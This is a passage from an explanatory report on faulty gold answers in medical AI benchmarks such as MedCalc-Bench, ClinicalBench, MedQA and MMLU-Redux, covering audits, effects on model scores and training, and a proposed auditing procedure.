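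Pairing this note with the calculator that corrects sodium for high blood sugar was a matching error, because the patient's blood sugar was low. High blood sugar dilutes the sodium in the blood, so the formula raises the sodium value for every unit of glucose above 100. This patient's glucose was 33, so the script, though its arithmetic was right, lowered the sodium from 141 to 139.392.

### The audit in three phases

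Ye and colleagues began with an automated check to see whether the gold answers needed closer study. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, each item's note, question and gold answer, along with the record of how the benchmark had derived that answer. The model judged each item in five separate runs, and the researchers flagged the item if the model found a clinically meaningful error in at least four of them. They flagged 279 of the 1,047 gold answers (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators.

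A physician on the team picked seven flagged items from their own specialty and agreed with the model on all seven. This is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 65%, and the physician could see the model's criticism when judging the items.

Next, the same model recalculated every answer blind, from the note and question alone. It could look up scoring rules, run code for the arithmetic, and abstain. The researchers generally accepted an answer if at least four of five runs agreed, and sometimes if three agreed and another was close.

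This gave Ye and colleagues recomputed answers for 887 items. The recomputed answer differed from the gold answer by more than 5% on 220 of these and was an abstention on another 66. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least this share of the gold answers is probably wrong or impossible to compute, since the 160 items without a recomputed answer are likely to include more errors. The two phases gave similar rates, but both used the same model and they may have flagged different items.

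Finally, three of the paper's authors, all physicians, reviewed 50 items selected from a list ranked by how far apart the two answers were. They divided the items by specialty, and one physician per item calculated the score from the note, in most cases without seeing either answer.

| | Original gold answers | Recomputed answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed with the physician | 10 of 50 (20%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
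| 95% interval | 11% to 33% | 60% to 84% |
| Average relative error | 72.7% | 20.1% |

The recomputed answers were much better, but they still differed from the physician's on 13 items. The team used the physicians' answers for the 50 items and looked for scoring rules that the model had consistently misread. When it found one, it also revised the recomputed answers to other items that used the same calculator. This lets one physician's correction fix many items, but it can spread a physician's mistake too.

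### How many gold answers are wrong

The 20% comes from 50 items that the researchers chose for disagreement, so it does not measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark. If the gold answers are right on all 761 items that the recomputation did not flag and on 20% of the 286 that it did, then 78% of the gold answers in the test set are right. This estimate is probably too high, because the 761 include the 160 items on which the model could not settle on an answer.

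The physicians' results also weaken the claim that at least 27.3% of the test set's gold answers are wrong. If 20% of the flagged answers are acceptable, about 229 are wrong, or 21.9% of the test set. If the 160 unresolved items have the same error rate as the resolved ones, the total rises to about 26%.

Both figures are rough. The 50 items had some of the largest disagreements, so gold answers on the other flagged items may be right more often. But the researchers counted a whole-number score below 20 as agreeing with the physician's if it was within one point, while the benchmark requires an exact match, so some of the ten "agreements" may be wrong by the benchmark's rule. About a quarter seems a fair estimate. An earlier clinician review by Wang and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, recommended removing only 10.3% of the items but largely took the remaining gold answers as valid.

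Some items have no single right answer. The physicians' comments often mention notes that cover several visits when the question does not specify which one to use. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) gives the example of a 51-year-old man whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. His estimated kidney function is about 61 mL per minute with the first value and 30 with the second. Khandekar and colleagues intended models to use values from the first day of admission, but acknowledge that this day can be hard to identify.

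Scoring rules also differ between guidelines. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. Under older US guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, and under current guidance they multiply them by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Some US states still seem to use the old rule.

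### The effect on model scores

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues graded four leading models on the 887 items against both the original and the new gold answers. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answers, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the new ones.

Their scores against the original answers were close to the most a good model could achieve, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a good model from a perfect one. The original and recomputed answers agree on 601 of the 887 items, so a model that reproduced every recomputed answer would score only 67.8% against the originals. The model with 69.4% presumably matched some original answers that the recomputation changed.

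The true understatement may be a little smaller than 16 to 23 points, because most of the new answers also came from a language model and the tested models may share some of its misreadings. The problem still affects published results. Ye and colleagues infer from their own reruns that Anthropic used the original gold answers when it reported 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Wrong gold answers are only one reason for low scores on MedCalc-Bench. Models also have to remember each calculator's rules, which doctors normally look up. Krohn-Grimberghe tested a mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, on a later release with corrected answers, and supplying the rules raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. The rules came from the benchmark's own files, so part of the gain may come from the model following the benchmark's version of a rule, whether or not it was right.

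### Training on wrong gold answers

To see whether wrong gold answers also harm training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original gold answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

In each round of practice, the model wrote eight answers to an item. An answer earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for matching the recorded answer. The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward *Rᵢ* with the average reward for the eight answers, *R̄*:

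*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − *R̄*

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the gold answer is wrong, one of the eight answers repeats the mistake, and the other seven are clinically correct. The average reward is 0.2125, so *A* is +0.7875 for the mistaken answer and −0.1125 for each correct one, and the model learns to make the mistake.

Both copies began at 28% accuracy on the 50 items that physicians had answered. The table gives their average accuracy late in training, with gaps calculated before rounding.

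| Test items | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 with recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |

The 13.5-point gap is probably larger than it would be on typical items, because the 50 items had large disagreements. Abstention may account for part of the gap. The original gold answers always give a value, so the copy trained on them never earned a reward for abstaining when a note lacked information. The ranking used to choose the 50 items also put abstentions at the top.

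The published 95% interval for this gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, also looks too narrow. It seems to account for how much scores varied between versions of the models saved late in training, but not for the choice of items. A score of 52% on 50 items has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so a different set of 50 items could give a noticeably different gap.

The 887 items reduce that problem but introduce another. One copy of the model was trained on recomputed answers and then tested against answers from the same process, so it could score higher by reproducing Gemini's patterns, including its mistakes. Neither test is conclusive alone, but together they are good evidence that the original answers limited the model's performance. The effect was much smaller on MedQA and two later releases of MedCalc-Bench, where the copy trained on recomputed answers led by about one point.

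The training method suggests one reason why so many wrong gold answers did not do more damage. If none of the model's eight answers matches a wrong gold answer and all follow the format, they all earn the same reward, so *A* is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the item. A bizarre value such as −2.75 therefore probably wastes an item more often than it misleads the model. Consistent errors, such as those from a script that always counts one value twice, are more harmful because a model can learn to reproduce them.

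### Using disagreement to save physicians' time

Ye and colleagues designed their audit to save physicians' time, because physicians are scarce. Models can easily recalculate a thousand scores, and physicians then read only the items on which the old and new answers conflict. In the group of 50, physicians disagreed with the original gold answer on 40 items. If about a quarter of all gold answers are wrong, a random 50 would have contained 12 or 13 wrong ones, so the selection let physicians find about three times as many wrong answers per hour.

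Physicians never see a mistake that GPT-4 and Gemini both made, a drawback similar to that of having a single clinician screen items. Checking a random sample of the 601 items on which the answers agreed would show how common such mistakes are. If physicians checked 60 and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for those 601 items would be about 6%.

Running the model five times filters out most erratic mistakes. If each run independently rejected a sound gold answer one time in ten, at least four of the five would do so for only about one sound answer in 2,000. But if the model misapplies a scoring rule, it can do so in all five runs, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Using models from several companies would help, although their training data overlap.

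The physicians' answers need checking too. Only one physician answered each item, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. As authors, all three also had a stake in the audit. They were blinded on most of the items, which limits any resulting bias but does not remove it. Two outside physicians could have answered the same 50 items, adding 100 readings, to show how much the 74% and 20% depend on who did the checking. The team has published its models' outputs and the physicians' answers, so others could still do this.

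### Errors in the scripts

Checking a script takes much less work than checking notes, and a single fix can correct many items. Working alone with help from several language models, Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 scripts with their clinical sources and reports more than 20 errors. In the script for the Charlson index, which adds up a patient's chronic illnesses, a misspelling of "disease" in the name of one value meant that patients with liver disease got no points for it. The medical professionals who verified GPT-4's values could not have caught this error, because the values were correct.

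Corrections can also be wrong. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives a point for a blood urea above 7 millimoles per litre, which is about 19.6 in the American unit. The script gave the point for any value above 19. Krohn-Grimberghe changed this to above 20, so a patient with a value of exactly 20 wrongly lost the point. Another change replaced a liver score, MELD-Na, with its successor, MELD 3.0, which updates the score but doesn't necessarily correct an error. A clinician should review changes like these before they alter gold answers.

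Krohn-Grimberghe also examined the mistakes that remained when a stronger model had the rules. GLM-4.6V failed 198 of 1,100 items in the later release, and GPT-5.2 solved 140 of those 198. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the other 58 mismatches to faults in the gold answers or grading and 29 to likely model errors, and left 10 undecided. Ten of the 19 came from one mismatched name in the script for APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care. This breakdown is also circular, because it relied partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers, but the APACHE II fault is easy to confirm by reading the code.

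*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites the audits as a reason for using corrected answers. That is sensible, but the APACHE II fault was in a release that was already supposed to be corrected.

### ClinicalBench

People checked the extracted values in *MedCalc-Bench* before publication, but no physician reviewed the first version of the answers in *ClinicalBench*. The emergency physician Alex Stinard used a language model to draft those answers to 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, based on facts that software had extracted from their records. After a pilot review of 30 questions, he made 54 corrections, aimed at the worst errors, and used the corrected answers to test models.

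The later audit took place after those corrections and covered 120 questions. Stinard rated only 44% of the reference answers fully correct, and decided to keep 45 questions as they were, correct the answers to 55 and replace the other 20. Two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and found defects in 61% to 64% of the reference answers. It is unclear how far the reviewers agreed about which answers were defective, because the paper gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.615 but also states that the study did not formally measure agreement.

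Many of the errors follow a pattern. The software treated "history of heart failure" as meaning that the heart failure was over, but doctors usually mean a chronic condition that the patient still has. It treated "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as doubt about whether the patient had swelling, when the doctor was unsure only of the cause. In eight answers, it listed a disease from the family history as the patient's own. None of the audited answers about medication changes was fully correct, because the software mixed up drugs ordered during the hospital stay with those prescribed at discharge.

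Those medication questions also show how a bad reference answer can raise a score. On 15 of them, an automatic grader that looked for keywords gave Stinard's question-answering system 100%, but in the audit Stinard judged none of the 15 fully correct. The paper attributes this to the grader, which detected drug names but did not check whether the comparison was right. The system and the reference answers both relied on facts extracted automatically from the records, so shared errors may also have contributed.

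Across the whole audit, bad reference answers more often lowered models' scores. When the reference answer was wrong, the model's answer was still right 59% of the time. Stinard built the system, wrote the benchmark, did the first audit and founded a company that is exploring uses for the technology, so the outside physicians' findings matter more than usual. Those findings support the conclusion that most of the reference answers need revision.

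When Stinard published the paper in May 2026, 46 of the 55 answers had draft corrections, and full physician validation was still to come. The corrections cover only the audited questions, and the answers to the other 280 probably contain similar errors. A few software faults caused many of the errors, so it would make sense to fix the software and redraft all 400 answers before asking physicians to check them.

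## Separating wrong gold answers from model errors

ClinicalBench's wrong gold answers lowered some scores and raised others. The effect of wrong gold answers on a model's score depends on how many there are and how often the model gives the same wrong answers.

### The effect on a score

Let *e* now stand for the share of items with a wrong gold answer, *a* for the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* for how often it reproduces a wrong gold answer. The benchmark gives a point for each sound item the model gets right and for each wrong gold answer it repeats, so its observed accuracy is

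*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Suppose that 5% of the gold answers are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong gold answers reproduced (*m*) | 10% | 90% |
| Observed accuracy (*S*) | 93.6% | 94.75% |

Model B scores higher than model A, even though model A is better at medicine. A model that always gave the clinically correct answer would score 95%, only 0.25 percentage points more than model B.

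Model B overtakes model A if

*e*(*m*_B − *m*_A) > (1 − *e*)(*a*_A − *a*_B)

If *e* is 5%, the difference in *m* must be more than 19 times the difference in *a* to reverse the ranking, so a three-point lead in *a* holds unless *m* differs by more than 57 points. Google's physicians unanimously judged 2.9% of MedQA gold answers wrong. At that value of *e*, the factor is about 33, and a three-point lead cannot be reversed because *m* would have to differ by more than 100 points. A difference in *m* of about 17 points would still reverse a half-point lead. Wrong gold answers therefore mainly threaten close rankings, like those at the top of MedQA.

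When *e* is large and *m* is low for every model, all the scores fall together. This happened on MedCalc-Bench, where the original gold answers understated the scores of four leading models by 16 to 23 points.

### Why a model repeats a wrong gold answer

If a wrong gold answer has one clinically correct alternative, a model with accurate medical knowledge will choose that alternative, so its *m* will be near zero. A model can still repeat the wrong answer because it has learned the same misconception as the writer or relied on the same faulty source. *ClinicalBench* argues that its defects are unlikely to reverse the comparison between its two set-ups, because both answered the same defective questions. This argument holds only if *m* is similar for both. A system that reads the automatically extracted facts on which the reference answers are based could easily have a higher *m*.

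Memorisation is another possible cause. *DCR* (2025), which measures how much of a test a model has already seen, distinguishes exposure to the questions alone from exposure to the questions with their answers. Only exposure to the answers can directly teach a model a wrong gold answer. Memorised answers raise *a* as well as *m*, so they can inflate the whole score. In simulations in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), heavy exposure to test items inflated accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 13.1 points compared with accuracy on unseen items.

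Wrong gold answers can help to detect memorisation. If a model names the ninth cranial nerve as the one that controls chewing, for example, it is unlikely to have got that answer from medical knowledge. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which studies word meanings rather than medicine, describes a test for memorisation. If models are repeating published answers, their accuracy should fall on the items whose answers have since been corrected. The paper treats the result as evidence rather than proof, because the test detects only exact repetition. A medical version would need plainly wrong gold answers, because a knowledgeable model can match an ambiguous one without having memorised it.

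Another test is to reword the questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's results on the original wording and on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. Memorizing the exact text helps a model only on the original. The finding in the title suggests that a gap in *m* as wide as the one between models A and B is unusual, perhaps because most models were trained on much the same public text.

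The evidence that models have memorized medical benchmark questions is mixed. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. The best models came close to the original about a quarter of the time, and on average models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. But two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 successful reconstructions, and both classified 107 as inferable from the options. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail. In another check, models had to complete a question from its first half. They came close to the exact wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts when told which benchmark the question came from, and in 4 of 2,160 when not told.

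These results make word-for-word memorisation of the questions unlikely. They are weaker evidence about *m*, since a model might retain the link between a case and its answer even if it cannot reproduce the case.

### Tracing o1's mismatches to their source

MedQA's questions came from question banks that are still maintained, so an evaluator can look up the originals. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, and its answers differed from the gold answers on 63 of the 1,273 questions. They found each of the 63 in its source bank and compared the original with MedQA's version.

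| Finding | Mismatches |
|---|---:|
| Missing a figure needed for the answer | 14 |
| Ambiguity that the source bank later fixed | 12 |
| Neither fault found | 37 |

Only some missing figures are obvious from the question's text. One question refers to a plot of pressure against volume in a patient's heart, with a normal plot for comparison, and MedQA includes neither. Another describes a woman with a burning feeling behind the breastbone and never mentions an image. The original question included a chest scan showing scarred lungs, and clinicians need that scan to work out the cause. A clinician who saw only MedQA's version would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

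The ambiguous questions lack a decisive detail. In one, a three-month-old girl has a heart murmur and trouble breathing while feeding, and the options include a chromosome deletion and alcohol exposure before birth. The source bank later added that she had muscle spasms when someone took her blood pressure. This points to the deletion, which can cause spasms by lowering calcium. In another, a 78-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine and trouble finding things around the house. If this confusion is new, it could be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. The revised question says it is part of her known dementia, so she needs no treatment for the bacteria.

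Dropping the 26 flawed questions raises o1's accuracy from 95.1% (1,210 of 1,273) to 97.0% (1,210 of 1,247). About two-fifths of its apparent errors therefore came from faults in the questions.

This is strong evidence about those 26 questions, because the missing figures and later revisions are documented. It is weaker evidence about the other 37, which Liu and colleagues call confirmed model failures, because the source banks may contain uncorrected errors and no panel of clinicians answered those questions blind. Other models' results give some support to calling them model failures. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the gold answer to 18 of the 37, GPT-4.5 to 15 and DeepSeek-R1 to 14. Many of those answers can therefore be reached from the text, unless the models had memorised them.

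Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 flawed questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Liu and colleagues tested later, flagged six. Evaluators should therefore not take a model's confident answer as a sign that the question is sound.

### The bias from checking only mismatches

Liu and colleagues looked up only the questions that o1 had missed, so their correction could only raise its score. If a model matches *C* of *N* gold answers and the evaluator drops *r* of its mismatches, the score rises from *C*/*N* to *C*/(*N* − *r*). They did not check the 1,210 questions on which o1 matched the gold answer, so o1 kept the points for any wrong gold answers it had matched.

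Some of those matches are probably on faulty questions. Google's physicians unanimously faulted about 94 MedQA questions. If they were right, o1 matched the gold answer on at least 31 faulty questions.

The effect on the score depends on whether the evaluator drops faulty questions or corrects them. Suppose 24 of the 1,210 gold answers that o1 matched, about 2%, are plainly wrong. If the evaluator drops those questions too, o1 scores 1,186 out of 1,223, which is still 97.0%. If the evaluator corrects the gold answers, the 24 matches become model errors and the score falls to 1,186 out of 1,247, or 95.1%, which erases the whole gain from dropping the 26 mismatches.

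Auditing only one model's mismatches is especially unfair when comparing models. Suppose models A and B each match 950 of 1,000 gold answers. Each has 20 mismatches on defective items, and the other model matches the gold answers to those items. If A's developer finds and drops the 20 defective items that A missed, A's score rises to 96.9% (950 of 980) and B's falls to 94.9% (930 of 980). A now leads by two points, although the models are equally good.

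### An audit carried out by language models

In their audit with Claude Opus 5.5, Nananukul and Kejriwal included 60 questions drawn at random from the 1,448 whose gold answers every model had matched. They mixed these with the questions that models had missed or disagreed about, and did not give the auditor a question's group or any model's answer to it. The table breaks down the 125 upheld flags by group.

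| Fault | Leading models disagreed (445) | All twelve missed (107) | All twelve solved (60) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong gold answer | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Outdated gold answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally defensible alternative | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 65 | 0 |

Plainly wrong gold answers were concentrated among the questions that every model missed. Where the leading models disagreed, nearly all the faulty questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, as one would expect if each model's answer fit a different reading of the question.

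Agreement among the models on a different answer was not a reliable sign of a fault. At least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of the 107 universally missed questions, and the flag was upheld for 59 of those 94 (63%). It was also upheld for 6 of the other 13 (46%), but 13 questions are too few to show a clear difference.

#### Why the order hardly changed

When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 flagged questions, only one tie broke, between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both had matched 2,671 of the 3,076 gold answers (86.83%). On the remaining 2,951 questions, Flash matched 2,652 (89.87%) and Pro matched 2,643 (89.56%). Pro fell behind because it had matched 28 of the flagged gold answers, while Flash had matched 19.

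The models' order stayed stable partly because of which questions were audited. All twelve models had missed 65 of the flagged questions, so none had a point to lose on those, and only the other 60 could separate the models. The audit also skipped all 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed but the twelve models' results were mixed. It would therefore have missed any wrong gold answer that the four leading models repeated while a weaker model gave the clinically correct answer.

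None of the 60 solved questions was flagged, which is encouraging, but the Wilson upper limit on the fault rate is still 6.0%, or about 87 of the 1,448 questions that every model solved. That is more than the number of flags in either of the other groups.

#### What the audit needs from clinicians

No clinician has confirmed the flags. The auditor may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking. It may also make some of the same mistakes as the exam writers, which would lead it to approve wrong gold answers. The review was not blind, because the auditor had access to the gold answer when it chose its own. The only human evidence is slight and comes from the veterinarian who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts. The veterinarian could also flag suspicious gold answers, and flagged two.

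Clinicians could start with the 125 flagged questions, since Nananukul and Kejriwal have released them with both reviewers' reasons. In one question about emergency care, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the gold answer was to check the pulse. An emergency physician with the relevant guideline could probably decide which answer is correct in a few minutes. But the clinicians should also review a sample of unflagged questions, mixed in without saying which are which, or nobody will know how many faults the auditor missed.

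### When no model gives the gold answer

If every model misses a question, either the question is very hard or something is wrong with it. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. No model gave a fully correct answer to 845 of them (42.1%).

Most of the benchmark's items (1,586) come from the US guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which a language model helped turn into questions. The other 419 come from published case reports of colorectal cancer, and their gold answers are the treatments the patients received.

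To find out whether wrong gold answers explained the failures, the researchers gave 80 of the 845 items to two oncologists. They rated whether each gold answer was clinically correct and whether they could find it in the guideline, without seeing each other's ratings or any model's answer.

| Result | Items (of 80) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both called the gold answer wrong | 2 (2.5%) | 0.7% to 8.7% |
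| At least one called it wrong | 3 (3.8%) | 1.3% to 10.5% |
| Both found it in the guideline | 76 (95.0%) | 87.8% to 98.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures are real. For the guideline items, that is probably mostly right, because wrong gold answers would not explain most of the failures even at the upper limit of 10.5%.

But the sample does not represent all 845 unsolved items, because the researchers deliberately took more of the types that a reviewer might question. They also included only three colorectal items, although such items make up 278 of the 845. If one of those three gold answers was wrong, scaling up would give about 93 wrong colorectal answers, or 11% of all the unsolved items, but three items are far too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the colorectal gold answers did markedly worse in the audit. This is unsurprising, because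 journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a model that recommends the standard treatment may be giving good advice even though the patient's doctor did something else.

The count of wrong answers also leaves out a common kind of defect. The oncologists could rate a gold answer "arguable", and the paper says that all nine items that every model got completely wrong were "correct or arguable". An arguable gold answer may have an equally defensible alternative, which would make the item defective. The oncologists also had the gold answer in front of them, so anchoring may have made them too accepting.

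#### Mismatches caused by grading

A model can also fail an item because the grader rejects a good answer. Zhang and colleagues' grader is a fixed program that compares the wording and structure of a reply with the gold answer and marks it correct, partial or incorrect. It marked all nine models' replies partial on 481 of the 845 unsolved items.

Two other oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts. They agreed with 97.3% and 91.0% of the "partial" verdicts they reviewed, and would have marked the rest correct. An item counts as unsolved only if the program denies full credit to all nine models, so one wrong denial can make a solved item count as unsolved. If 2.7% to 9% of "partial" verdicts were wrong, independently for each model, then 22% to 57% of items with nine such verdicts would have at least one reply that deserved full credit. The real figure is probably much lower,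 because the partial replies to unsolved items were mostly poor and the program's mistakes are likely to recur on the same items. The oncologists who reviewed the gold answers could not have detected this problem, because they saw no replies.

#### Why the two audits differ

The language model judged the gold answer wrong in 18 of the 107 questions that every model missed and found other faults in 47 more, while the oncologists jointly judged only 2 of 80 gold answers wrong. The reviewers and their standards differed, but so did the difficulty of the tests. Only 3.5% of the questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's set were missed by every model, so a few dozen defective questions could account for most of them. The same number of defects would be a small share of the missed questions on a test where models miss 42%.

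*LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases, uses a quicker check. If bad questions were causing the low scores, different models should do worst on the same cases. The researchers listed each model's 100 lowest-scoring cases and calculated the Jaccard similarity between each pair of lists, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The values were generally below 0.4, and the researchers concluded that the low scores came from the models' weaknesses.

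That conclusion is too strong. If two lists of 100 share *s* cases, the similarity is *s*/(200 − *s*), so two lists that share 57 cases have a similarity just below 0.4. Low similarity also cannot rule out ambiguous questions that models interpret differently. The check is useful for finding cases to review, but those cases still have to be reviewed.

### MMLU-Redux and its medical subjects

Random sampling avoids the bias of starting from mismatches, because a question's chance of review doesn't depend on how the models answered it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, took 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the gold answer. Where possible, they traced the question to its source. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux,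 has 5,700 questions labelled by type of fault.

The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The rate varies enormously among the medical subjects.

| Subject | Wrong gold answer | Other faults | Total (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| College medicine | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Anatomy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Professional medicine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
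| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fault rate across these six subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each, is about 9.7%, but without virology it is 1.4%. Many of the wrong virology answers belong to easy questions, and the researchers suspect that someone miscopied the answers from a textbook's online quiz. In one question, the gold answer for preventing future outbreaks of Ebola is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. An average over all the medical subjects would overstate the fault rate in the sound ones and understate it in virology.

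Ten leading models of the time scored 55% to 60% on virology as a whole and 86% to 93% on the 43 questions without faults. GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the full subject (60% to 57%) but lower on the questions without faults (86% to 93%). With these figures, and with *e* as the share of all faulty questions, the formula gives an *m* of about 40% for GPT-4 and 30% for Llama. This looks like a real example of the reversal between models A and B.

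The rankings are fragile, however, and the fault labels are more reliable evidence. Scores of 93% and 86% on 43 questions mean 40 and 37 correct answers, so chance could explain the difference. Gema and colleagues highlight Llama's rise from 16th place to first, but the first ranking covers many more models than the second, and Llama shares first place with three others. Some of the paired scores also cannot come from the same set of answers. In human sexuality, where 17 of 100 questions were faulty, GPT-4's score reportedly falls from 91% to 43% when those 17 are removed. A model that answered 43% of the other 83 correctly could not have scored above 53% on the whole sample, even if it had matched every faulty gold answer.

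The researchers also suggest that models may have memorised some faulty questions, because in professional law and formal logic they did at least as well on these as on the sound ones. A simpler explanation is that most of the faulty questions in these subjects had more than one correct option, and a model can match one of several correct answers without having seen the question before. Of the 18 faulty law questions, 11 had this fault and only two had a wrong gold answer. In formal logic the figures were nine and one out of 13.

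MMLU-Redux is also useful for testing automatic auditors. With passages from Wikipedia to consult, Claude 3 Opus found 83% of the faulty questions, but its *F1* of 0.29 implies that most of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 is far newer and presumably much better. Running it on these 5,700 questions would give an error rate for the kind of audit that Nananukul and Kejriwal did, although the published labels may be in its training data.

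### A procedure for auditing a benchmark

An evaluator who wants to know how much of a score is due to faulty gold answers can combine the strengths of these audits.

1. **Run every model first.** Sort the items by whether all, some or none of the models matched the gold answer.
2. **Sample each group at random.** Review a larger share of the items that models missed, since more of them will be faulty, but always include matches. Record what share of each group the sample covers.
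3. **Review blind.** Mix the groups together and have at least two clinicians answer separately, without the gold answer, the models' answers or the name of the group. Let them abstain or choose several options. Then show them the gold answer and record any change of mind.
4. **Settle the disagreements with sources.** Trace the item to its original where possible, and have a suitable specialist check the current guideline. A clinician's mismatch with the gold answer is a reason to investigate, because the clinician may be wrong.
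5. **Choose the remedy before looking at its effect on scores.** Correct a wrong gold answer, accept every defensible option, and restore missing information or accept abstention. Drop only the items that nobody can repair.
6. **Rescore every model on the same revised items.** Never revise an item for one model alone.

The evaluator has to account for the sampling shares when adding up the results. Suppose that clinicians review all 63 of o1's mismatches on MedQA and a random 200 of its 1,210 matches. They find 20 wrong gold answers among the mismatches and 2 among the matches. The raw rate, 22 out of 263, is 8.4%, which is too high because the sample includes every mismatch but only about a sixth of the matches. Two in 200 matches corresponds to about 12 in 1,210, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 32 wrong gold answers in 1,273 questions, or 2.5%.

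The same numbers give a corrected score for o1. If its answer was clinically correct on 15 of the 20 mismatches, it gains 15 points there and loses about 12 on the matches, for an estimated accuracy of (1,210 + 15 − 12)/1,273, or 95.3%. Auditing only the mismatches would have given 96.2%.

Two hundred matches is a sensible minimum here. If the clinicians found no wrong gold answers among them, the upper limit on the rate of wrong gold answers would be 1.9%, or about 23 of the 1,210, roughly the number that would cancel out the gain in Liu and colleagues' audit. At the 255 seconds per rating that Google's physicians took, two clinicians would need about 37 hours between them to rate the 263 items, plus time to look up the disputed ones.

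The evaluator should report each model's original and revised scores, with the number of items corrected, expanded or dropped. The original score allows comparison with earlier results, and the revised one is the better estimate of accuracy. If the audit covered only a sample, the revised score needs an interval that accounts for sampling uncertainty. Reporting *m*, the share of the known wrong gold answers that each model reproduced, also helps, since a high value suggests that the model may have earned some of its other points by recalling memorized answers. If the clinicians cannot settle an item, the evaluator can calculate the scores with and without it and check whether the ranking changes.

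## Keeping gold answers up to date

An audit can establish which gold answers were right at the time. Some will become wrong as medical advice changes, so a benchmark needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

### How a sound gold answer goes wrong

A new guideline edition can reverse earlier advice. Yet most medical benchmarks treat medical knowledge as fixed, as *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) points out. *SentryLine* (2026) gives the example of American breast cancer guidance, which changed the chemotherapy threshold for many patients in 2019 after a large trial. A gold answer taken from the 2016 edition could now be wrong for the same patient.

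Some fields change much faster than others. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* reports that only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older cancer benchmark, were still current, compared with 92.2% of the liver cancer questions. The liver cancer guideline has only one to three new versions a year.

Outdated gold answers can make an improved model look worse. After a small model was trained on current guidance, its accuracy on up-to-date lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, while its score on the old lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.

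Outdated gold answers can also reward a model for giving old advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85.1% of the old lung cancer answers, but only 43.8% of those answers were still current. Even if it matched all the current ones, it must also have matched about 73% of the outdated ones (41.3 of the other 56.2 points). A model that always followed current guidance would score only about 44%, unless some of the outdated answers had changed only in part. Few models would repeat a miscopied letter, but outdated advice was once standard and still appears in training text. So *m*, the share of wrong gold answers that a model reproduces, is likely to be higher for outdated answers than for random mistakes.

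Governments also change the rules on subsidies, billing and vaccination, sometimes from one day to the next. A copied question can become outdated when the question bank it came from corrects the original, as happened with some MedQA items.

### AusClinBench

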